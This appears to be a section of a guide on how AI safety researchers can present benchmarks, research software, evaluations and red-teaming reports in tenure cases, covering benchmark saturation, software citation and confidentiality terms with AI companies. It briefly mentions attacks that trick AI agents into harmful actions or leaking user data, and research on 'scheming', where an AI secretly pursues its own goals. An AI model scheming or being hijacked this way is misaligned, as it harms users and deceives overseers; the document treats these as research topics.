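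People also rarely write memoirs about datasets that failed. If 50 assistant professors had made similar bets in 2007 and one had succeeded, the advice Li received would have been sound for the other 49. To estimate the odds, someone would have to trace junior professors who spent years on a dataset, including those who left academia, and compare them with similar colleagues who did other work.

A candidate can safely follow the way Li's team presented ImageNet. The 2009 paper introduced the dataset and showed its value in three tasks. NeurIPS now uses the paper as an example of work that belongs in the Evaluations and Datasets track.

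### What makes a benchmark scholarly

A committee can reasonably ask what anyone has learned from a benchmark, even a popular one, that consists only of 400 difficult questions and a table of AI models' scores. A scholarly benchmark also needs a defined concept, evidence that the tasks measure that concept, baselines for comparison, and an honest account of its limits. Researchers in psychology and education call this match between tasks and concept construct validity, and they have argued for decades about how to establish it.

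GPQA meets all four requirements reasonably well. David Rein, then at New York University, and colleagues released it in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The concept is specific. The questions should be ones that experts can answer and other clever people can't, even with the internet. To check this, the team gave them to both groups. Experts in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour spent on each question. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got 39 percent. A reader can use these figures to interpret a score of 50 percent, which would be impossible from the questions alone.

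On a benchmark with 448 questions, a score of 39 percent has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a single run can't reliably separate two models that are three points apart. Reporting such a gap as progress is a statistical mistake that a careful external reviewer will notice.

Many published benchmarks have methodological weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues, covered 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16 percent of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. It also found vague or disputed definitions of what the benchmarks were meant to measure, and tasks that tested other abilities besides the intended one. For instance, a model might fail a reasoning test because it formats its answers wrongly. All of these benchmarks had passed peer review,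 so a committee can't treat publication as proof of validity. The review appeared in the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, so criticism of benchmarks can earn a publication too.

Safety concepts are especially hard to define precisely. TruthfulQA, which researchers at Oxford and OpenAI released in 2021, tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, such as myths about health. It passed peer review and became one of the most widely used tests of honesty in language models. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer to nearly 80 percent of its multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, because the wrong answers shared recognizable patterns. Members of the original team responded with a new version of the test. By then, more than three years had passed since the release, over half of a typical probationary period.

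A broader doubt is whether safety benchmarks measure safety at all. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on many safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that the two rose closely together on several well-known ones. A developer could therefore improve its score on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model. A candidate can answer this objection in advance by running the same comparison and reporting the result in the benchmark paper.

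In the research statement, the candidate should explain each of these points in a sentence or two of plain language. For example, "I defined deception in a way that researchers can measure, showed that human judges agree on it, and found that larger models do it more often" describes research in terms a historian on the college committee can follow, whereas "I built a benchmark that 40 groups have used" describes an activity.

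### Benchmarks that expire before the tenure vote

AI models improve so quickly that a benchmark can go from very hard to nearly useless before its author comes up for tenure. There is no agreed threshold for saturation, but the dates for two well-known benchmarks, GPQA and Cybench, give an idea of the speed. GPQA measures capability, although it was built partly to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Cybench, from a team based mainly at Stanford, consists of 40 hacking tasks from professional-level competitions. It is a safety benchmark because AI companies and government institutes use it to check whether models have become dangerous.

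| Benchmark | Released | Best model at release | Near saturation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (capability) | November 2023 | GPT-4, 39% | Gemini 3 Pro, 92%, November 2025 | 24 months |
| Cybench (safety) | August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17.5% | Claude Opus 4.6, about 100%, February 2026 | 18 months |

The scores within each row aren't perfectly comparable. The later GPQA result covers only the 198-question subset that developers usually report, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 repeated attempts at the Cybench tasks. Neither difference affects the overall comparison much. OpenAI's o1 had already passed the experts on GPQA in September 2024, ten months after the benchmark's release.

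An assistant professor who starts in September 2026 and spends 20 months building a safety benchmark would release it and submit the paper in May 2028. NeurIPS would accept the paper that September. If the benchmark lasted as long as the two in the table, it would saturate between November 2029 and May 2030. Her department would ask for external letters in the summer of 2031, at the start of her sixth year. By that July, the benchmark would have been saturated for 14 to 20 months.

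Her mid-term review adds to the confusion. If it takes place in spring 2029, the benchmark will be less than a year old and may be at its most popular, so the reviewers could reasonably tell her to build another one. Two years later, different readers might see the same work as a test that every model passes.

A rejection would do more harm to this paper than to most. The track rejects about three in four submissions. If she had to wait for the next NeurIPS, her acceptance would come in September 2029, only two months before the earlier of the two saturation dates. She can shorten the delay by submitting to another conference in between. She can also keep the test items private until the first decision by using the private preview links that some hosting platforms offer to reviewers, but other researchers couldn't start using the benchmark until then.

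Some academics regard quick saturation as a sign of failure. They argue that if a benchmark lasts only 18 months, its tasks may have been too easy or too narrow, or its answers may have leaked into training data and made the scores meaningless, whereas a good theorem stays true. Committees in fields where scholarship lasts for decades may find this argument natural, and it is sometimes correct. When scores jump because models have memorised the answers, the benchmark no longer measures what its author intended.

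Others see saturation as a sign of use. Developers tend to work on the abilities that prominent tests measure, so a benchmark that many companies tried to beat has probably influenced what they built. But saturation doesn't prove use, because general progress can also saturate a test that developers have never heard of. For example, a new model might score 98 percent on a professor's obscure set of questions that no developer has used.

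Saturation alone is weak evidence for or against a benchmark. A committee should ask whether, before saturation, developers reported their scores on it, whether its results changed anyone's view of what models could do, and whether scores rose because models became more capable or because answers leaked. A benchmark that does well on these points has served its purpose, and it remains useful as a record, as an old opinion survey does. GPQA's expert baseline, for example, still helps historians of AI estimate when models overtook specialists on this kind of question.

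Saturation can be the most important result of a test of dangerous abilities. While models failed most of Cybench, a company could point to their low scores as evidence that they weren't yet capable hackers. Once a model solves nearly everything, the company can no longer make that argument and needs harder tests. A committee that marks down the benchmark at this point would be penalising its author for a test that detected what it was built to detect. By contrast, a near-perfect score on a refusal test, which measures how often models decline harmful requests, may mean that models have become safer, or only that developers trained them on the published prompts.

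A candidate can prepare for saturation from the start. NeurIPS expects benchmark papers to address it, so the paper can state how much room for improvement remains and what a near-perfect score would and wouldn't show. Keeping some items unpublished lets the candidate test later whether models have memorised the public ones. When scores approach the maximum, the candidate can study why and publish the findings, since NeurIPS lists research on saturation among the topics it wants. That second paper counts as research under almost any criteria, unlike routine upkeep of the test.

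## Presenting research software and open-source tools

A software tool is harder to present than a benchmark paper. The paper contains results that a committee can read, while the tool's contribution often appears in other people's papers. If a professor releases a library for inspecting language models and three other groups use it to make discoveries, those groups publish the discoveries, and the professor has a repository and a manual to show for several years of work.

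Research software is code that people create during research or for a research purpose. *Institutional Policy Pathways for Supporting Research Software* (Barker, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international set of principles. The definition excludes operating systems and other general products that researchers only use.

### Four ways to put a tool in the dossier

A software paper describes a tool and doesn't need to report a discovery made with it. Journals that publish such papers include *SoftwareX*, launched in 2015, and the *Journal of Open Source Software*, launched in 2016. Their reviewers install and run the program. The *Journal of Open Source Software* charges authors nothing and reviews submissions in public, so the main task is preparing the code for other people to use, with documentation, tests and an open licence. The committee then gets a refereed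 publication and a record of experts using the software. At Colorado Springs, such a paper could presumably count as one of the 15 refereed publications that earn an "excellent" rating. But reviewers mainly check that the software works and that other people can use it, so acceptance doesn't show that the tool contains a new idea.

Some traditional journals also accept papers about software. *Elevating the Role of Software as a Product of the Research Enterprise* (Smith, Norman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the American Astronomical Society's journals accept them on equal terms with other papers, but it has no firm data on whether astronomers value the two kinds equally. Candidates who write statistical packages can ask rOpenSci, a community of scientific programmers, to check their code against written standards. A committee can use the result as evidence of quality, though not as a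 publication.

A candidate can deposit a fixed version of the code in an archive such as Zenodo, which gives it a DOI, a permanent identifier like those used for journal articles. This is free and usually takes less than an hour. A committee can then confirm who the authors are, which version they released and when. It can't judge the software's quality from the deposit, because nobody reviews deposits.

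A methods paper presents a new technique, and the tool lets other people use it. This option takes the most work because the candidate needs a result that will persuade referees, but the committee can treat the paper like any other in the file. Some of the credit for the software then comes through citations of the paper. At Monash University in Melbourne, the econometrics and business statistics department has built nearly 100 R packages alongside its research on methods. Vu (2025), in *Open source R software development*, credited the packages with thousands of extra citations of the original papers. That is the department's own account, and nobody can confirm it without comparing similar methods that had no package. Only the people named on a methods paper get credit from it, so someone who joins the project two years later and rewrites half the code gets none.

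The candidate can also submit the software itself as one of the selected works. This takes little extra writing, but the rules must allow it and the readers must be able to run the program. Inria, France's national computing research institute, considers software when it recruits and promotes researchers. Girault and Grigori explained that its evaluation committee began discussing software in the early 2000s, and that a working group set up in 2011 wrote a form on which researchers assess their own programs. A committee with no such form and no programmer among its members can do little but rely on outside letters.

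If a tool contains a new method, the candidate should usually write the methods paper first and archive each major release. A software paper makes most sense when no other paper describes the tool's design. If the candidate publishes both papers, the dossier should explain what each adds, or a sceptical reader may conclude that the candidate has published the same work twice.

### How far researchers cite software

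In 2016 a working group of FORCE11, an organisation concerned with scholarly communication, published principles for citing software. Under these principles, software is a legitimate product of research, and authors should cite it in the reference list as they would an article. A citation should credit everyone who contributed to the software, lead readers to it and name the exact version. It should also include a unique identifier that will last even if the software is no longer available.

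Researchers follow these principles only partly. Amato and colleagues observed in 2025 that citing artifacts is "not yet standard practice" in computing. In *Software in the scientific literature* (2016), James Howison and Julia Bullard examined 90 biology articles and found that only 31 to 43 percent of software mentions came with a formal citation. Those articles appeared before the principles, so current rates may be better. A German Psychological Society task force gave a tiny but more recent example in a 2022 draft, published on R-bloggers as *Research Software in Academic Hiring and Promotion*. Of the 20 latest publications it found on response surface analysis, a statistical technique, seven used the R package RSA, and two of those didn't cite it.

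Tools that run inside other tools lose even more credit. *Assessing rigor and impact of research software for hiring and promotion* (Brandmaier, Ernst and Peikert, 2024) compares NLopt, a collection of optimisation algorithms, with lme4, a statistics package that partly depends on it. NLopt had 1,711 citations on Google Scholar, while lme4 had more than 58,000. Brandmaier also noticed that researchers had begun to cite a package that wraps his clustering software instead of the software itself. An AI safety professor who writes a component that evaluation frameworks call in the background should expect to lose citations to those frameworks in the same way.

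Credit can also arrive too late for tenure. Travis Oliphant was an assistant professor at Brigham Young University when he wrote NumPy, which became the standard Python library for numerical arrays. Version 1.0 came out in 2006, and he left for a software company in 2007. For years many researchers cited a 2011 article on NumPy whose three authors did not include him. The paper they usually cite now, with Oliphant among its 26 authors, appeared in Nature in September 2020. A committee that counted citations in 2007 would have seen very little of NumPy's eventual influence, though these dates don't show whether he would have been denied tenure because of his work on it.

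Candidates can reduce the loss by making the tool easy to cite. They should choose one preferred reference, put it in the repository and on the first page of the documentation, and give each release its own identifier. The Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation, has pointed out that software fits badly into a system built around fixed articles because it changes constantly. Astronomers have partly solved this by indexing programs alongside papers. Smith and colleagues reported that by 2019, nearly 100 journals in astronomy's main literature database included citations to software registered in a shared catalogue.

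### Showing an intellectual contribution

Even perfect citation data would not show whether a piece of software made an intellectual contribution. Amato and colleagues warned that someone can write valuable software that many people download but "not make any significant intellectual contribution". They wanted reviewers to judge the ideas that went into an artifact as well as its use. For example, thousands of researchers may need a program that converts safety datasets from one file format to another, but they might learn nothing from how it works.

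The same guidance defines an engineering contribution as using an artifact to do something "that could not be accomplished previously". A candidate should therefore explain the problem that made the tool hard to design, the idea that solved it, and a piece of research the tool made possible.

NNsight is a Northeastern University library for inspecting neural networks. The largest language models are hard to inspect because commercial services normally return only a model's output, and few universities can afford the hardware to run a very large open model themselves. With NNsight, a researcher specifies in ordinary Python code which internal values to read or change. The library records these instructions as a graph and can send it to a shared server, where many people use one copy of the model. The team's 2025 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations describes the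 design and compares its performance with earlier tools.

One of the designers could explain this in two sentences of a research statement: "Few academics could study the internals of the largest open models because running one costs too much. We found a way for many researchers to run different experiments on a single shared copy." An expert can check that claim, whereas "I lead a popular open-source library" would invite the objection that Amato and colleagues raised.

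The candidate should then name studies that depended on the tool. Brandmaier and colleagues recommended naming one to three projects that benefited directly from it. The best examples are studies that would have been difficult with any other software. Researchers can already inspect smaller models with TransformerLens, a rival library, so an experiment on a small model would be weak evidence for NNsight. An experiment that needed remote access to a very large model would be much stronger evidence.

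Some of what developers learn while building a tool is never published. They may discover that users misunderstand one interface and prefer another, then change the program without explaining why. Simply Statistics' *Software as an academic publication* (2018) recommended that developers write such lessons down, even as a few bullet points. It cited as a model the 1996 article in which Ross Ihaka and Robert Gentleman introduced R and discussed their experience of designing it. A page of design notes written at the time is also more convincing than an explanation written in the tenure year.

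Some useful tools, such as file converters, will still fail this test, and their developers would do better to claim service credit than to invent a theoretical contribution. Committees should be equally strict with papers. Many conference papers make small changes to existing methods, and a committee that counts them without asking what anyone learned from them has no good reason to demand a major new idea from software.

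### Whether maintenance is research

A sceptic may accept the first version of a tool as research, but not the later work on it. Most of that work consists of fixing bugs, answering users and keeping up with changes in other software. It keeps the tool usable but doesn't produce new knowledge, and the Computing Research Association itself classifies such work as service.

In defense of maintenance, Brandmaier and colleagues argued that it is often more work than writing the software. The German task force added that a single paper can't reflect years of continuing work by a changing team. Both points are true, but neither fully answers the objection that maintenance isn't research. Teaching a large course also takes a great deal of work, and that doesn't make it research.

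Some software maintenance produces knowledge. When developers update a library for inspecting language models to support a new kind of model, they may have to establish whether a measurement that worked on older models still means the same thing. Or they may find a bug that distorted results in published studies, rerun those studies and learn which conclusions still hold. Other researchers can learn from either project. As with new findings from a benchmark's upkeep, the candidate can publish the results as research and leave only the routine fixes under service.

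### How few institutions assess software

Between 2023 and 2025, two international bodies, the Research Software Alliance and the Research Data Alliance, ran the PRO4RS Working Group on institutional policies for research software. The group, which had more than 100 participants, collected 38 policy documents and coded them against 15 categories, such as licensing, research data, infrastructure, training and research assessment. Its paper *Identifying Gaps in Research Software Policy* (2025) reports that many institutions mentioned software in policies on infrastructure, licensing or open science, but few dealt with reforming research assessment.

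The group looked for policies that supported software, so a typical university probably does even less. But the group could collect only public documents, and some universities may give credit under internal guidelines. The Research Software Alliance's *Institutional Research Software Policies* records that collection continued until mid-2026. The Research Data Alliance endorsed the group's final recommendations in February 2026. A candidate can use the collection to find precedents to show a department chair, but should check that each one covers promotion, not just licences or storage.

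Academic research often produces software, but very little of it may reach formal evaluation. Barker and colleagues cited a study that found that nearly half of the grants the Australian Research Council awarded from 2010 to 2019 had led to software. In Australia's 2015 national research evaluation, conference papers made up 67 percent of outputs in the field named Computer Software, journal articles made up 29 percent, and non-traditional outputs rounded to zero, according to the Australian Research Council's *0803 Computer Software*. The rules on what universities could submit may partly explain why there were so few non-traditional outputs.

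Research organisations in Europe may be moving faster. In a survey that Barker and colleagues cited, 10 of 16 organisations said they considered open-source software, code or tools as an element of open science when judging a researcher's record. They were asked only whether they considered software, so the result doesn't show how much it mattered.

### Monash's expert panel

At Monash Business School, one of the working group's four case studies, academics can request research output points for software. An expert panel convened by the faculty reviews each submission, according to Monash University's *Academic Performance Standards for Research, 2024* (2024). These points matter because the school sets minimum research expectations, which academics can meet through publications, research income or impact over five years. Monash University's *Sources and Forms of Evidence for Promotion* lists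 meeting a faculty's research output targets as evidence for promotion. But the school advises candidates to present a portfolio across all their research activity, so a successful software submission is only part of the case for promotion.

The school keeps the panel's detailed procedure on its intranet. Its public guidelines do give the general tests that any output must pass before the university will classify it as research:

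- substantial scholarly activity, including discussion of the relevant literature and citations that let a reader trace sources
- originality
- validity, which peer review or a commercial publisher's quality control must establish
- an increase in the stock of knowledge
- a form that lets the knowledge spread.

The guidelines apply these tests to editorials, and the panel may adapt them for code. Most repositories would have trouble meeting them if they were taken literally. NNsight is original and easy to share, but source code doesn't normally discuss earlier literature. Its peer-reviewed conference paper does. An applicant with no paper would be wise to submit a short scholarly account of the design with the code.

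The school already employed people who built widely used packages, which probably helped. *Shape Research Software*, from the Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC), describes a podcast in which Rob Hyndman, a Monash statistician known for forecasting software, discussed how the policy was developed. A department without such colleagues may find it harder to staff a panel.

### The German points system

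The German Psychological Society's 2022 draft tried to do what the Computing Research Association never has, and state how many papers a piece of software is worth. Candidates could list up to five programs. For each one they rated their own involvement from 0 to 3 in three roles: design and architecture, coding and debugging, and maintenance and support. The average of these ratings was then multiplied by points for the software's level:

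| Level | Typical software | Points |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Single scripts with loose documentation | 0.25 |
| R2 | Tested software with fairly extensive documentation | 1 |
| R3 | Major project with regular updates, systematic testing and outside quality control | 2 |
| R4 | Critical infrastructure that hundreds of research projects use | 6 |

The draft's worked example gives the main developer of RSA, an R3 package, the top rating in all three roles and a total of 9 points. By the draft's own table, the total should be 6.

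Suppose a professor led the design of a tool like NNsight (3), wrote a little of the code (1) and helped regularly with maintenance (2), for an average of 2. The professor gets 4 points if the committee places the tool at R3 and 12 if it places it at R4, so the result depends mostly on whether hundreds of projects use the tool. A separate list in the draft converts software into "paper equivalents", on top of any paper that describes it. An active co-developer of a well-developed package gets credit for one paper, and a regular co-developer of critical infrastructure gets credit for two. Moving from R3 to R4 therefore triples the professor's points but only doubles the paper equivalents.

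Brandmaier and colleagues objected that the levels mix quality with popularity. Even a carefully tested tool can never reach R4 if its field is small. They proposed scoring rigour separately, based on tests, documentation and maintenance, and judging impact mainly from a short written statement. They also wanted to halve the maximum score for software without an open-source licence, because outsiders can't check how well its developers tested it. That penalty could be unfair to a safety researcher who withholds an automated attack tool because criminals could use it.

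The version published in 2025 kept software as a third type of research output, next to papers and datasets, but limited the category to reusable software that represents a substantial scholarly effort. Gärtner, Leising and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Responsible Research Assessment II* that its criteria for software were "still under development". They reported close agreement between raters who applied the criteria for papers, but no comparable test for software exists yet. A candidate can cite the German work to argue that software belongs under research, but shouldn't treat its point values as an accepted way to weigh software against other outputs.

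### CDUR applied to NNsight

CDUR is a procedure for reviewing research software in four steps: citation, dissemination, use and research. Teresa Gomez-Diaz and Tomás Recio published it in 2019. It gives no total score and does not convert software into an equivalent number of papers, because its creators thought each kind of output should have its own scale. The committee decides how much weight to give each step.

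In *Research Software Challenges*, a talk in London, Gomez-Diaz (2026) was still using a narrower definition of research software than Barker and colleagues did. It covers code that an identifiable team built and used to produce a result in an article or other scientific contribution. A safety tool might not qualify if its developers released it for others before publishing anything with it.

The table below uses the levels from a hypothetical hiring case that accompanied the procedure and gives a provisional assessment of NNsight for a major contributor. A tenure committee would need to set its own levels.

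| Step | Basic | Good | Excellent | NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Clear reference with authors, version, date and the candidate's role | Also lists the other research software it needs | Full metadata or a software paper | Excellent, if the candidate explains their role |
| Dissemination | Available to the committee | Open-source licence and a sound release procedure | Software management plan available to the committee | Good, or excellent with a plan |
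| Use | Committee can run the examples and reproduce published results | Code identifies the methods behind it and gives references | Good documentation, testing and version control | Probably excellent, once someone has run it |
| Research | Good software and papers; minor contributor | Several papers and a funded project; major contributor | Other teams use and cite it; major contributor or leader | Excellent |

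The research rating depends on the candidate's contribution as well as the tool. NNsight has a large grant from the US National Science Foundation, and researchers at other universities use it, but a student who fixed a few bugs would still get only a basic rating. The use rating is the hardest to fill in, because someone has to test the software. Under CDUR, evaluators should look at the source code as well as run a few examples. Few tenure committees have a member with the time and skill to do this. A candidate can make testing easier by supplying one example that runs in ten minutes on an ordinary laptop and reproduces a known result.

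CDUR suits a tenure case better than the German points do, because the committee can see a tool's strengths and weaknesses. But it is also easier to ignore, because a department that counts 15 papers has no obvious way to add three ratings of "excellent" and one of "good" to its count.

### When AI agents write the code

AI agents now write much of the code in many software projects, which weakens some of the evidence that committees used to rely on. The size of a program, for example, is now weaker evidence of hard work, because an agent can produce thousands of lines in an afternoon. Brandmaier and colleagues had already advised against counting lines of code, partly because inefficient and repetitive programs have more of them.

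Documentation and tests now take less work to produce too, so a tool can look like an R3 project long before anyone has checked it properly. If the same agent writes the program and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. This matters a great deal for safety tools, because a library that reads values from the wrong layer of a neural network could run without crashing and still spoil every study that uses it. Committees should look for independent checks, such as a reproduction of published experiments or a comparison with another tool.

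Schemes that reward coding also need adjusting. Under the German draft, a main developer with top ratings in all three roles gets 6 points for an R3 tool. If the committee rates the candidate's coding at zero because agents wrote the code, the total falls to 4. That might be too harsh on someone who specified every component and reviewed the results. CDUR works better here because it gives credit to scientific leaders who write little of the code.

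Amato and colleagues' test is whether the software contains an intellectual contribution, and it becomes more important as code gets easier to produce. A committee could ask what another competent group, with the same agents, would struggle to recreate in a month. The answer is probably nothing for the file converter, but for a good inspection library it may be the choice of problem, the central design idea and the evidence that its measurements are correct. Agents can also suggest designs, so candidates should be ready to explain which alternatives they rejected and why.

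Candidates should also state what AI agents did. A sentence or two is enough: "AI agents wrote most of the code from my specification. I designed the interface and checked the code's output against three published experiments."

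## Presenting evaluations, red-teaming reports and technical reports

A report on how an AI model behaved is harder to check than a piece of software. A committee member can usually still run software years after its release, but a company may withdraw an AI model before the report's author comes up for tenure. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025, so the findings of people who tested it before release, such as Andrew White, were about an obsolete product within about two years.

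Testing methods also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and asked them questions as a user would. Such tests may miss what a model does when it works alone for hours with access to other software.

Many of these reports never go through peer review, and some are confidential. In the worst case, the committee can't read the report and no independent expert has read it.

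### Three routes to research credit

The most durable option is to publish the method instead of the single result, because a paper on the method would still be useful after the evaluated model is retired. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try biological scenarios of their own and score how much the models would help a novice compared with an expert. A professor on such a panel could later use publicly available models to study how closely experts agree when they give such scores.

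The professor would lose the finding about the particular model, which may be what the public most needed to know. A methods paper also takes more work, since referees will expect tests on several models and a comparison with existing methods. Sometimes the method itself is confidential. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, withholds the details of its methodology because people who knew them might manipulate the tests.

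A candidate who wants credit for the result itself can remove the hazardous and confidential material and submit a public version to a venue that accepts audits and red-teaming, such as the NeurIPS track. Referees can judge only what is left, and if the paper omits how many attempts the testers made and which safeguards were on, nobody can tell whether a 10 percent failure rate is alarming. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, provides a useful minimum: readers should be able to assess the quality and limits of an evaluation, and other evaluators should be able to replicate it where feasible. A public version that falls short of that probably isn't worth submitting.

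The remaining route is post-hoc review, in which the department asks outside experts to assess a report after its release, as historians do for some public work. It suits a technical report that many people have already read and that its authors have no reason to rewrite as a paper. The best-qualified reviewers may work outside universities, and the department's rules may not allow them to serve. The National Academies reported that the University at Buffalo broadened its pool of external reviewers in 2024.

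Review after publication comes too late to improve the original report, and a department that counts refereed publications probably won't count a report reviewed this way. Reviewers may also be gentler when they know that someone's job depends on their answer. The department can reduce this problem by asking reviewers what changes they would have required before publication. It should also arrange the review no later than the candidate's mid-term evaluation, so that the candidate can still correct the report.

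A public review would be stronger evidence than one written only for the personnel file, because other experts could challenge it. Some biomedical funders already accept something similar. In 2022 the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) were among the organisations that backed the use of reviewed preprints in research assessment, according to infoDOCKET's *Funders Support Use of Reviewed Preprints in Research Assessment* (2022). A preprint is a paper posted online before a journal or conference has accepted it.

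### Testing for a company or a government

Academics who test unreleased models usually sign a confidentiality agreement, and its terms may determine whether the work helps them get tenure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's agreements with outside testers. These agreements let testers use the work for academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

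The definition of confidential information covers the tester's own work, the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and the terms of the agreement. Read literally, it means a professor needs OpenAI's permission to show a tenure committee the report, or even to show the contract to explain why the report is missing.

The definition of an unreleased model also includes "versions and snapshots". Outside testers often work on an early version that the public never gets, so their results could remain confidential after the finished product goes on sale. One excerpt exempts academic publications based on a generally available version, so the professor could repeat the tests on the released model and publish those results. But the released model may have stronger safeguards, so the paper would describe different behaviour.

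The same excerpt ends confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. That may still be too late for an assistant professor whose department requests external letters in summer 2031, because anything the company disclosed after summer 2029 would still be confidential. The excerpts use different names for the parties and probably come from more than one agreement, so a tester can't assume that all of these terms will apply.

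OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has cleared reports by the specialist testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. But the excerpts do not limit its reasons for refusing approval or set a deadline for a reply. An outside tester's independence is also worth less to readers if the company can block an unwelcome paper. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, argued at a workshop described by Princeton CITP that evaluations can be biased when companies write their own tests and grade themselves.

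Government work has its own restrictions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a consortium on measuring and testing AI, which professors can join only through their universities. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the university's agreement must name everyone who contributes, even informally, so the office that signed it can confirm a candidate's participation. Describing the work is harder because members may make only one fixed public statement about the consortium, which names the organisation rather than the person. A CV on a personal website counts as a public statement, though a confidential dossier probably doesn't. Outside articles need clearance from NIST.

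When the findings must stay secret, the committee needs someone who can confirm what the candidate did, most obviously the company employee or government official who supervised the testing. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, so a committee should treat praise from the company with caution. A letter is more useful if it gives facts, such as when the candidate did the testing, which part they designed and what the company changed as a result.

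Public documents are better still. When OpenAI prepared to release its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the models' worst-case abilities. Their feedback changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. An assessor could point a tenure committee to that record, with a letter confirming which recommendations were theirs. Often the public record covers only the organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly described their work with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A professor on secondment to the institute would still need a letter about their own part in that work.

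A professor has the most power to negotiate before the testing starts, and should try to get these terms in writing:

1. The professor may list the project, the dates and their role in a CV and dossier, and may show the committee the publication terms.
2. The company will answer a request to publish within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and can refuse only to protect confidential information or correct factual errors.
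3. Results from an early version become publishable once the company releases the product based on it.
4. One or two outside reviewers may read the full report for the tenure case if they sign a confidentiality agreement.
5. A named employee will confirm the professor's contribution in writing, even if everything else stays secret.

The university's contracts office can help a professor keep the right to publish. Many research universities refuse research contracts that let a sponsor block publication. A professor who signs as a private consultant may lose that protection.

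### How security researchers get credit for vulnerabilities

Computer security researchers have faced the same conflict between secrecy and credit for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product normally reports it privately and gives the company time to fix it, often about 90 days. The company then publishes a notice, which usually names the finder. Most serious flaws also get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that began in 1999. The researcher can then write a paper.

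Meltdown, a flaw in most Intel processors of the time, is an example of how this works for academics. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria and several other institutions reported it to Intel in 2017. It became public in January 2018, and the team presented a peer-reviewed paper that August at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. The catalogue entry established that the flaw was real, and the paper explained why it existed and what other processor designers could learn from it.

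A catalogue number alone is weak evidence of research. The catalogue gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024, and many described routine mistakes found with standard tools. There is little published evidence on how tenure committees treat these entries, but committees would be wise to ask whether finding each flaw took a new idea, just as they would ask whether writing a piece of software did.

AI safety has no equally well-established system. The CVE catalogue lists some flaws in AI products, but not usually a model's tendency to give dangerous advice. Such behaviour may appear in only some attempts, and a company can remove it in an update without telling anyone. The nearest equivalent is a company's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers attacks that trick an AI agent into harmful actions or into leaking a user's data, and the behaviour must be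 reproducible at least half the time. If the company accepts a report, the candidate can cite the acceptance to the committee as outside evidence that the finding was real, but it doesn't replace a paper about the flaw.

Security researchers also have a stronger bargaining position than most people who test unreleased models, because anyone can buy a processor, look for flaws and decide when to publish. Testers who need special access to a model have to accept the company's terms. An assistant professor who can choose should therefore do most of this work on released or open-weight models, and take on confidential projects only when the access would allow a discovery that nobody could make without it.

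### Why some safety researchers skip peer review

Many AI safety reports could go through peer review but don't, because their authors think it takes too long. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to spend on writing. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that researchers have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference takes place.

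All three run non-profit organisations and don't need to persuade a tenure committee. An assistant professor who writes a report with them has to persuade one, and so faces a disadvantage that the co-authors don't.

Speed is a good reason to post a report immediately, but not a reason to avoid peer review afterwards. Researchers can post a report and submit it to a conference the same week, and then they only need to spend time formatting the paper and answering referees. They may also skip peer review for reasons that have little to do with time. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to give three reasons for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to.

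The habit has hurt the field's reputation in universities. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded work on AI alignment as "very fringe". He has also written that unsupported claims on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, lead some established academics to dismiss the people who post there. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore mainstream venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. That complaint may be the most damaging to a tenure candidate, because those researchers could write the external letters and would have to say whether the work is original.

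These are opinions, not accounts of tenure decisions. Attitudes are also changing. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about religious recruiters, but she also called safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia.

The main argument for peer review is that it catches errors, especially ones a close-knit group is likely to miss. A group of researchers quoted in Transformer compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research of 50 years ago. They warned that people who worry about dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and said that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers. A referee from outside that set is more likely to ask whether the behaviour has a more ordinary explanation.

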